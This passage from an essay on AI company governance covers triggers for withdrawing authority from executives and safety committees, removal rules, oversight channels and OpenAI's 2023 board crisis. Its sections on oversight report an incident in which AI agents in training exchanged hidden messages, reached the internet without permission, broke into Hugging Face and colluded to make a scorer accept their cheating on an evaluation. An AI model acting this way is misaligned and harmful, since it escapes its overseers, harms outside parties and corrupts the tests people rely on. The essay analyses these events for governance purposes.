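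- **"Customers, dates and budgets"** stops executives from classifying a military contract, an early launch or a cut to monitoring as purely commercial.
- **"Directors and executives"** covers the people who usually make release decisions, as well as the board above them.
- **"Benefits lost through delay"** prevents the committee from treating delay as free.
- **"However they plan to spend it"** rules out the argument that profits serve humanity because the company will do good with them. If founders think this is too strict, they can write an exception for funding, with a limit on the risk they'd accept, before they need the money.
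- **"Without the safeguards set for it"** gives outsiders a definite breach to look for. The committee's power to stop other releases deals with dangers that the thresholds miss.
- **"Before they decide"** makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. People can still lie in the record, but they have to do it before they know how the release will turn out.
- **"May not work for the company or sit on its board"** keeps the people who want a release from deciding whether the clause applies to it. In September 2026 every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board.
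- **"90 days' public notice"** gives outsiders time to object. The company can still strengthen its rules immediately.
- **"A model already in training"** stops the company from lowering its standard for a model once it has started spending money on it.

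## Choosing the events that trigger withdrawal

A written standard sets out how directors should decide, but they shouldn't always lose their authority for breaking it once. A committee that files its reasons a day late has broken the rules, and so has a chief executive who hides a failed test to protect the value of his shares. If the principal treated both alike, it would dismiss people over late paperwork or, more likely, dismiss nobody. It needs to choose its triggers in advance and decide how it will respond to each.

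### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | AI example | Proof needed | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty | A chief executive brings a launch forward to raise the share price before he sells his shares | His reason for the decision | Dismissal, and an override if the release is dangerous |
| Breach of procedure | Executives release a model without the required safety case | The gap in the file | Override until they complete the step; narrower authority if they skip it again |
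| Serious harm | Criminals use a new model to shut down a city's water supply | The damage, and the model's part in it | Suspension during an investigation |
| Concealment | A manager deletes failed test results before the board meets | That he knew about the results and kept them from people entitled to see them | Dismissal, even if the release goes well |
| Incapacity | A safety committee has lost its only members who understand cyberattacks | Vacancies, missing skills or overdue reviews | Suspension or a transfer of work until the committee recovers |
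| Loss of confidence | A board no longer believes what its chief executive says about risk, but can't prove that he lied | A recorded vote, with reasons | Replacement, without a finding of fault |

Disloyalty means using authority for a purpose that the public-good standard rules out. The motive is hard to prove, because a chief executive who releases a model early to raise the share price can always say he wanted hospitals to have it sooner. His trading records and earlier decisions may help. If he normally insists on three weeks of testing, and accepted one week only when he had shares to sell, he should have to explain the exception. Dismissal for disloyalty is proportionate even if nobody got hurt, because the board can no longer trust the reasons he gives for his other decisions.

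A breach of procedure is much easier to prove than a failure to serve the public good, but easier to use as a pretext. An executive who resents a safety committee could search its files for a missed deadline and call that grounds for removal. The trigger should therefore cover only steps that could have changed a decision or that people keep skipping after a warning.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a review after serious harm should judge the decision to release the model rather than the outcome. Reviewers should ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated what they were unsure of, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. If decision-makers are dismissed for bad outcomes alone, they may behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. A committee that expected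 to lose its authority after any bad outcome could refuse to release a model that hospitals badly need.

But a board can't wait for the review to finish if the same executives are about to release another model. Serious harm should be enough to suspend them, and whether they return should depend on what the review finds. Near misses should count too, because a model that escapes from its test environment and finds nothing to attack has exposed the same weakness as one that escapes and attacks a hospital.

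Concealment often deserves a harsher response than the failure it hides. Suppose an executive who reports an incident has a 40% chance of losing his post. If he hides it, he has a 30% chance of being discovered and is certain to lose his post if he is, so hiding it is safer. The board could fix this by being more lenient with people who report promptly or by getting better at detecting hidden incidents.

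The board must also show that he knew what he was hiding. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident, but didn't understand its wider significance until July. Failing to understand a warning isn't concealment, although a team that often misunderstands warnings may be incapable of doing its job.

Incapacity needn't be anyone's fault, since a company may build models faster than a committee can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to review it. They call important questions about one generation that remain open when the company moves on to the next "review debt". A committee whose review debt is growing may be honest and hard-working, but its approval is weak evidence that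 the models have been adequately checked.

Loss of confidence requires the least evidence, so it is the easiest trigger to abuse. A board can reasonably stop trusting a chief executive whose reports keep turning out to be incomplete. But only the principal's confidence should matter, not that of executives whose releases a safety committee has blocked.

None of these events justifies permanent revocation by itself. Revocation makes sense when the same failure would probably recur under anyone in the post, which is close to Burke's condition that an abuse be incurable. If three chief executives in a row hide test results, the board should stop letting chief executives control the tests. Most failures will call for a much milder response. Bank supervisors' powers range from asking a question to withdrawing a licence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that supervisors use the milder powers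 a thousand times for every use of the most severe one.

### How removing loyal people encourages disloyalty

A trigger also affects how people behave before anything has gone wrong. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models this effect in elections. In the model, a politician learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which depends on both, so if the economy does badly, they can't tell whether the government was lazy or unlucky. They set a target and re-elect the politician if he meets it.

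A politician whose re-election depends on meeting a target does just enough to meet it, and only when keeping office is worth the effort. He can relax if the target is too low, but if it is too high, he gives up on re-election and enjoys the office while he has it. An AI executive who expects to lose his authority after the next incident, whatever he does, has a similar reason to stop trying.

In Ferejohn's model, a politician knows exactly what he must do to keep office, but AI executives can't be sure because a board may blame them for something they couldn't have prevented. A simplified formula can include this risk. The formula isn't Ferejohn's, and all the figures used with it below are invented.

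Suppose that keeping office is worth *R* to a chief executive and that he could gain *g* by being disloyal. If he is disloyal, the board withdraws his authority with probability *q*. If he is loyal, it does so by mistake with probability *f*. Loyalty is then worth (1 − *f*)*R* to him on average, and disloyalty is worth *g* + (1 − *q*)*R*. He does at least as well by staying loyal when:

(*q* − *f*)*R* ≥ *g*

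Let *R* be 100, *g* be 30 and *q* be 0.5. If the board mistakenly removes loyal executives 10% of the time, loyalty is worth 90 to an executive and disloyalty 80, so he stays loyal. If it does so 30% of the time, loyalty is worth only 70, and he does better by being disloyal.

The board catches disloyal executives equally often in both cases. The only difference is that loyalty protects the chief executive less. A board that dismisses someone after every incident, perhaps to calm the public, may therefore encourage the conduct it wants to prevent.

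A large enough financial gain can make a chief executive disloyal even if the board never makes this mistake. If disloyalty would earn him 60 instead of 30, it is worth 110 to him, while loyalty can't be worth more than 100. One remedy is to make him forfeit the gain if he loses his authority. Disloyalty would then be worth only 80 on average, because half the time he would lose both the money and the post. Even with a 10% error rate, loyalty would be worth 90, so he would stay loyal. Company founders hold so much stock that forfeiture may matter more than the exact wording of a trigger.

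The effect of threatening removal also depends on how much the post is worth to its holder. Ferejohn found that voters have more control when office is worth more to politicians, and less when those who lose it can return. Similarly, a researcher with three other job offers has little to fear from dismissal, as does a chief executive whose investors could force the board to take him back.

Ferejohn's most discouraging result is that voters who want different things lose control of a politician if each judges him only by what they personally receive. The politician needs to satisfy only a bare majority, and voters outside it can get in by asking for less, until he no longer has to give anyone anything. Voters can regain control by agreeing to judge him on the total benefit to everyone.

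AI directors could have the same trouble if some cared mainly about medical research and others about cyberattacks. The chief executive could satisfy a few of them and ignore the rest. This is a reason to agree on the public-good standard before judging anyone by it, even if each director would have written a different one.

Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that voters can do better by becoming more lenient over time. Their comment has the same title as Ferejohn's paper, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, and corrects his conclusion that voters should keep their target the same. Expecting easier targets later makes office more valuable to politicians, so they work harder at the start. In a simple version of the model, the chance of re-election begins at 50% and rises towards about 68%.

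An AI company's board should hesitate before copying this, because the politician's job in the model never changes, whereas a chief executive's later AI systems may be much more dangerous than his first.

### How much an incident proves

All the politicians in Ferejohn's model have the same abilities and motives, so removing one may deter the others, but the replacement is no better. In practice, a board also has to judge whether the people it has now are fit for the job. An incident is only partial evidence of their fitness.

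Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety committees are unfit, and in a given year 60% of the unfit committees and 20% of the fit ones have a serious incident. These numbers are also invented. Then 60 unfit committees and 180 fit ones have incidents, so a committee that has just had one has a 25% chance of being unfit. It is still probably fit, because fit committees far outnumber unfit ones.

If incidents in different years are independent, 36 unfit committees and 36 fit ones will have an incident in two consecutive years. A committee with that record therefore has a 50% chance of being unfit.

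How sure the board should be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that leaving an unfit committee in place does twice as much harm as removing a fit one. The board should then remove a committee when the chance that it is unfit exceeds one third. At exactly one third, the expected harm is the same either way, because the mistake that is twice as harmful is half as likely. One incident is not enough to raise the chance above one third, but two independent incidents are.

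Two incidents at the same company often aren't independent. Both might come from a fault in monitoring software that the committee inherited and hasn't had time to replace. Suppose that, after a first incident, 80% of unfit committees and 60% of fit ones have a second. A second incident then raises the chance that the committee is unfit to only about 31%, which isn't quite enough for removal.

The result reverses if the committee had plenty of time to fix the fault, because a fit committee would usually have done so. If only 10% of fit committees have a second incident, compared with 80% of unfit ones, the chance that the committee is unfit is about 73%. A board should therefore ask what caused the second incident and how long the committee had known about the cause, instead of just counting incidents.

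Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for removing a committee. If leaving an unfit committee in place would do four times as much damage as removing a fit one, the board should remove the committee when the chance that it is unfit exceeds 20%, and a single incident is enough to reach that level. If it would do 20 times as much damage, perhaps because the committee can approve publishing a dangerous model's weights, the threshold falls below 5%. Every committee starts with a 10% chance of being unfit, so the board would have to remove it before any incident had occurred.

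Replacing the committee would be pointless, because the next one would also have a 10% chance of being unfit. It would be more sensible to narrow the committee's authority. For example, the board could require two separate committees to approve any release of weights. If their failings are independent, the chance that both are unfit is only 1%. The board also shouldn't wait for an irreversible harm to show that a committee is unfit, because that evidence, though strong, would come too late to prevent the harm.

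Companies release too few frontier models for anyone to estimate the real probabilities well. A committee that oversees the most dangerous models will also have more incidents than one with an easier job, even if it is more competent. Still, a board that writes down its guesses beforehand can't easily change them later to protect a friend. It can also suspend a committee at a lower probability of unfitness than it requires for dismissal, because a fit committee can return from suspension.

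### At will or for cause

Even with good evidence, a principal can act only on the terms it set. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes delegating for efficiency from delegating for credibility. A board that delegates for efficiency, to save time or use someone's expertise, wants roughly the decision it would have made itself if it had known enough. It can therefore reasonably keep the power to dismiss that person at will.

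A principal may instead delegate for credibility, because other people don't trust it to keep its promises. Governments have handed control of interest rates to central banks partly because a minister who promises low inflation may cut rates before an election. The promise is more believable if the minister can't sack a central banker who refuses to cut rates. The holder of the authority is useful here because it can say no to the principal. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, notes that this goes against the usual advice to delegate to an ally.

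An AI company might employ safety researchers for efficiency and set up a safety committee for credibility. Anyone who holds authority but can be removed at will is accountable to whoever delegated it, but not independent of them. If the board can dismiss the committee as soon as it blocks a release, outsiders have no more reason to trust the committee than to trust the board.

A company can protect the committee's independence and still limit what it does with it. Majone himself, in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), favoured making independent regulators more accountable over making them less independent. A company could hold the committee accountable by having it publish its reasons and by listing disloyalty, concealment and incapacity as grounds for removal. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law and found that legal constraints on the European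 Commission were generally more common where lawmakers had delegated for credibility.

For-cause protection is weak if the board can rewrite the grounds for removal whenever it wants to remove a committee member. A board that can't be trusted to hold back a dangerous model might do this. Changing the grounds should therefore require the consent of someone other than the board, as with the public-good standard.

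### What the US Supreme Court decided

American judges argued about at-will removal in two decisions on June 29, 2026. The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its commissioners served fixed terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, a reason that is essentially loss of confidence.

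In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the commissioners' protection against removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power. Otherwise they aren't accountable to him, and he can't be accountable to voters for what they do.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, also suggested that Congress might never have given agencies so much power without for-cause removal protections. If they are right, ending those protections changes the terms of the delegation after Congress has made it.

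The second case, which had a different result, concerned Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to uphold the governors' for-cause protection, relying on the history of independent national banks. Roberts wrote that accepting the government's case would in practice make governors removable at will, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026).

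The government had claimed that "cause" included any concern a president might have about a governor's conduct or competence. Cook wanted a definition closer to the commission's three grounds. The majority rejected both and held that the misconduct must meet a substantial threshold, judged partly by its seriousness and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must also get notice and a chance to answer, perhaps only in writing. Cook could stay in office while the lower courts considered whether Trump had sufficient cause.

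Neither ruling stops a private company from protecting its safety committee. But if Congress created an agency to license AI models, it probably couldn't protect the agency's heads from dismissal at will, since they would be enforcing the law against companies. A president who wanted a particular model released could replace them.

Companies could borrow the procedure from Cook's case, with a change for people who can release models. Leaving someone in post during a dispute is fairly safe if her job is to stop releases, because the worst she can do is delay a useful model. It is much less safe if she can release one. An executive who contests his removal should therefore lose his power over releases until the dispute ends, while a member of the safety committee should keep hers unless there is strong evidence that she is disloyal or can't do the job.

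The same difference should affect the grounds for removal. A board should probably be able to dismiss executives at will, including for loss of confidence. It should be able to remove members of a safety committee only for cause, and loss of confidence shouldn't count. Wrongly removing an executive may delay a good model, but wrongly removing the committee may allow the release of a dangerous one.

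### Automatic withdrawal

A board may have the authority to act and still not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed in 2023. Switzerland's financial regulator had been worried about the bank for years and had used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest. The directors of an AI company may find it just as hard to act against a founder they admire.

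Automatic withdrawal avoids this by making authority lapse when a stated event occurs, without anyone having to make an accusation. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. An AI company could adopt a rule that executives lose the power to release models in the top cyber tier whenever the review of the previous one is unfinished, and regain it when the review is complete.

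Someone still has to decide whether the event has occurred. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that fixed rules shift discretion to defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. Executives could avoid the lapse by defining a "review" as a two-page memo, or by pressing a tired team to sign off. The people who certify that a review is complete therefore need at least as much protection from the executives as the safety committee does.

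Automatic rules work best for plain facts, such as a missing safety case, an overdue review or too few committee members to hold a vote. They work poorly for disloyalty and concealment, because someone has to judge what a person knew or wanted. A rule that automatically punished every reported harm would give people another reason not to report harm. Because an automatic rule applies whatever the explanation, it should only suspend authority. If a review is late because the building flooded, the executives should regain their authority once the review is finished, and nobody should lose their job.

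## Finding out whether a trigger has been met

A rule that suspends executives for skipping a review works only if someone else finds out that they skipped it. The company under suspicion owns the logs, runs the tests, employs the witnesses and writes the documents that its overseers read. A safety committee can ask for almost any information, but its members have to know what to ask for, and they have other jobs that limit their time.

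Facts can get lost as they are reported upward, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an engineer sees two AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, exchanging messages when they should be working separately. She tells her manager, who has seen stranger behavior and records it as a software fault. His director counts it among that month's 40 faults. The committee reads only that faults fell from 45 to 40, so it doesn't learn that the agents were exchanging messages.

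### Inspections and complaints

Legislatures have the same trouble with government agencies, which know far more about their own work than legislators do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways of coping. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, and they step in when someone complains. The paper argues that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less of legislators' time and point them to problems that voters care about. It was responding to critics who thought Congress was neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling.

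Inspection is better at finding frequent violations than rare ones. Suppose a committee examines five of a company's 100 test runs, chosen at random. If 20 of the runs broke the rules, the committee has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance is 5%. The company could improve those odds by telling the inspectors where to look, but the inspectors would then be relying on the company again.

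Complaints are better at exposing rare events, provided that somebody notices the event, knows who caused it and dares to report it. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Employees see more than outsiders, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. People also tend to complain after they have been hurt, which is too late to prevent permanent harm.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack

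The most detailed account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the company's own, in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet without permission | Around May 26, an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
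| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity | Responders trace it to a cyber evaluation whose agents are using the message board; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the service | Responders find signs that someone had gained administrator-level control, take the service offline and make repairs; the leaders in charge of incident response don't realise that the message board exists or what it means |
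| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and, from July 11, break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert points to agents inside OpenAI's systems | On July 20 investigators connect them to the attack, inform Hugging Face and begin containment |
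| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | |

The on-call staff's advice on June 27 may have been reasonable given what they saw. They were watching a test of hacking ability, where agents hacking things can look like a sign that the test is working. It is more troubling that the leaders responsible for such incidents still didn't know about the message board more than a week later, when the company was deciding whether it was safe to resume. Some responders had known about it since June 27.

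OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face raised an alarm with incomplete information. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI had the missing information and was asking about its own data.

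### What outsiders concluded

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigate the agents' behaviour. The researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in all (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheating.

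OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Its choice of dates may have mattered more. The version on Redwood's website gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, while Greenblatt's summary says OpenAI defined them as July 7 to 13. Both periods begin after staff first noticed the messages in May and end before the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work. The investigation is good evidence about the agents but can't settle whether managers behaved responsibly.

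The material was also too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Others have drawn harsher conclusions, mostly from OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Not For Private Gain infers that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and doubts that the company was considering only its mission, as its agreement with California requires. The dates alone don't support that inference, because they show what people decided but not why.

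The California Attorney General's allegation that OpenAI either ignored or missed warning signs covers two triggers. Staff who missed the signs may have been incapable of doing the job, while managers who understood them and carried on to meet a deadline were disloyal. The advice of June 27 is consistent with either. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But OpenAI's models attempt tasks millions of times in training and testing, according to the company's technical report, so a committee that inspected a small random sample of those attempts could easily have missed all of these cases.

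Little is known about what the Safety and Security Committee knew. OpenAI has said that the committee provides independent oversight and would oversee the investigation, and that the investigation went through the company's usual safety governance. But no published account seems to give the date when anyone told the committee about the messages, the June alert or the July crash. In September, Not For Private Gain still couldn't establish whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes.

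That date could determine which trigger applies, and to whom. If executives understood the danger and kept it from the committee, they are guilty of concealment. If they didn't understand it, the trigger is incapacity. If they told the committee in June and it did nothing, the nonprofit's board should ask questions about the committee.

### Attending meetings and reading reports

Each channel of information can fairly be judged by whether it could have brought the June 27 advice to the committee before the evaluations resumed on July 7.

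Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has no seat on the company's board. The California memorandum lets him attend board meetings and see the safety information directors receive, but executives largely decide what information that includes. In early July the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board themselves, so Kolter could have attended board meetings then without hearing of it.

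He can ask for more, and the committee's requests for data have delayed releases before, but somebody has to read what comes back. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. In its new protocol for misaligned behaviour, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a problem and who may stop a test, but the protocol as published sets no deadline for telling the committee.

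Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), so they hear whatever the company's directors hear. But a director who learned of a failure while serving the company and did nothing would have to report his own inaction to the nonprofit. Kolter was the only nonprofit director outside the company's board until September 9, when Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined only the nonprofit's board.

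California's attorney general also gets regular meetings with OpenAI. He can ask about incidents, but the company decides what to volunteer. If he isn't satisfied, he can issue a subpoena. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), but his office now accuses the company of providing very little in response to its subpoenas.

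The annual public report is slower still. The company must use it to show progress toward its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by late November. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how the company informed the committee of each incident and what the committee did in response. It also calls for figures on the committee's money, staff and access to technology.

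Those facts would be useful, but the company writes the report and could leave them out unless the attorneys general insist. Even if the company reported candidly in October, that would have been too late to stop anything that happened in July.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also requires AI developers themselves to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

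The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The messages in May and June hurt nobody, so a duty to report them would probably depend on the second category, and the company is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that is slow to understand an incident has longer to report it. The public sees only an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

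Whistleblowers can report a problem even when their company judges that there isn't one. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

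An engineer who disagreed with the June 27 advice could have gone to the attorney general that afternoon, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Thinking the messages were merely odd wouldn't have been enough. The internal channel might have been easier to use, but three months could have passed before a director heard about her report.

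SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

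OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI generally keeps such matters private, so outsiders can't check these claims.

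A company is entitled to stop its staff from giving away trade secrets, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But the remaining researchers can't check that either, and people in that position learn what is safe by watching what happens to their colleagues, as officials did in Hastings's Bengal. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. The committee also has less excuse for not investigating, since the three researchers addressed an open letter to it.

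### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can look for problems themselves rather than wait for someone to report them. In September, Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

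Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

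The evaluators will see source code, unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. But OpenAI helps decide where they look and whom they ask. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees presumably discuss many of their everyday concerns.

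OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones argues that an investigation on such terms isn't independent, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI and so isn't a neutral critic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

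The best of Apollo's terms cover what happens when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Suppose an employee tells an Apollo researcher that her colleagues advised against stopping a dangerous evaluation. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The committee wouldn't learn the withheld information from Apollo's report, but it would know where to start its own questioning.

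An evaluator in the building in May might have noticed the messages, if the messages fell within the agreed scope. A committee that wanted to establish the facts for itself could choose the evaluators, set their scope and have them report to it directly. It would also need to give them time. METR has since called for independent investigations of what caused serious incidents, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR and Redwood report proposed that the law require such investigations above a set level of severity, with the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

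### Writing the decision down

All these channels work better if companies keep records of their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record each important decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add what happened.

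An outside supervisor reads the whole record. The public gets a summary that names the decision-maker and states whether anyone challenged the decision and what the outcome was. The supervisor keeps challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee can object without facing retaliation. Anything left out of the summary needs a stated reason and a date when the omission ends.

On June 27, such a record would have listed the alert, the message board and the advice to continue. A supervisor who read it the next morning would have known about the message board more than a week before the evaluations resumed, while OpenAI's incident leaders did not. She might also have judged it harmless, in which case the file would have included her name too.

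The company still writes the record, so it can leave things out. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that staff may add an objection after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. Sending the supervisor a copy before the company acts would deal with late objections. It would also help with omissions, because a gap between the record and the system's logs is much easier to prove than a bad motive.

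The harder problem is the volume of records. Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of the small decisions that lead up to a release, including decisions to class an incident as minor. An AI company might make dozens of those in a week, and whoever is on call at night will write only one line about each. It would also be unfair to name that person as the owner of the decision when somebody much more senior wrote the rules for when to stop.

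OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its teams should pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company with that rule could require a full record only when someone wants to carry on despite an unresolved alert. The senior person who approved carrying on could sign the record, and there should be few enough records for a supervisor to read them all.

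## Withdrawing authority from inside the company

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had evidence against Sam Altman, the chief executive, and both the legal power and the votes to dismiss him. They did so on a Friday, but by the next Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had acted against him were leaving the board.

### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Investors in the business had no seat, and a nonprofit has no owners who can vote its directors out. McCauley later testified at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors",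 Piedmont Exedra reported.

According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board announced on November 17 that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. The board gave no example of anything he had concealed. It also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted to keep him as president, and Brockman quit the same day.

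According to Brockman, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew beforehand. The board made her interim chief executive. A day later, the press reported that the board was trying to get Altman and Brockman back, under pressure from investors and employees. On November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

On November 20 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Meanwhile the directors explored a merger with Anthropic,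 as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Arise News' *Ex OpenAI scientist says he spent year gathering evidence against Altman*.

The board gave in late on November 21. Bret Taylor, whom the employees' letter had proposed as a director, became chairman of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Altman got no seat at first but later rejoined the board. He testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He therefore helped set the terms for the new board, which would have the power to dismiss him again.

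### What the directors said under oath

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, had sued Altman and Brockman for turning a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. The trial, in April and May 2026, produced the fullest account so far of why the board had acted.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley spoke of repeated crises and of complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

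Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He put it in a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

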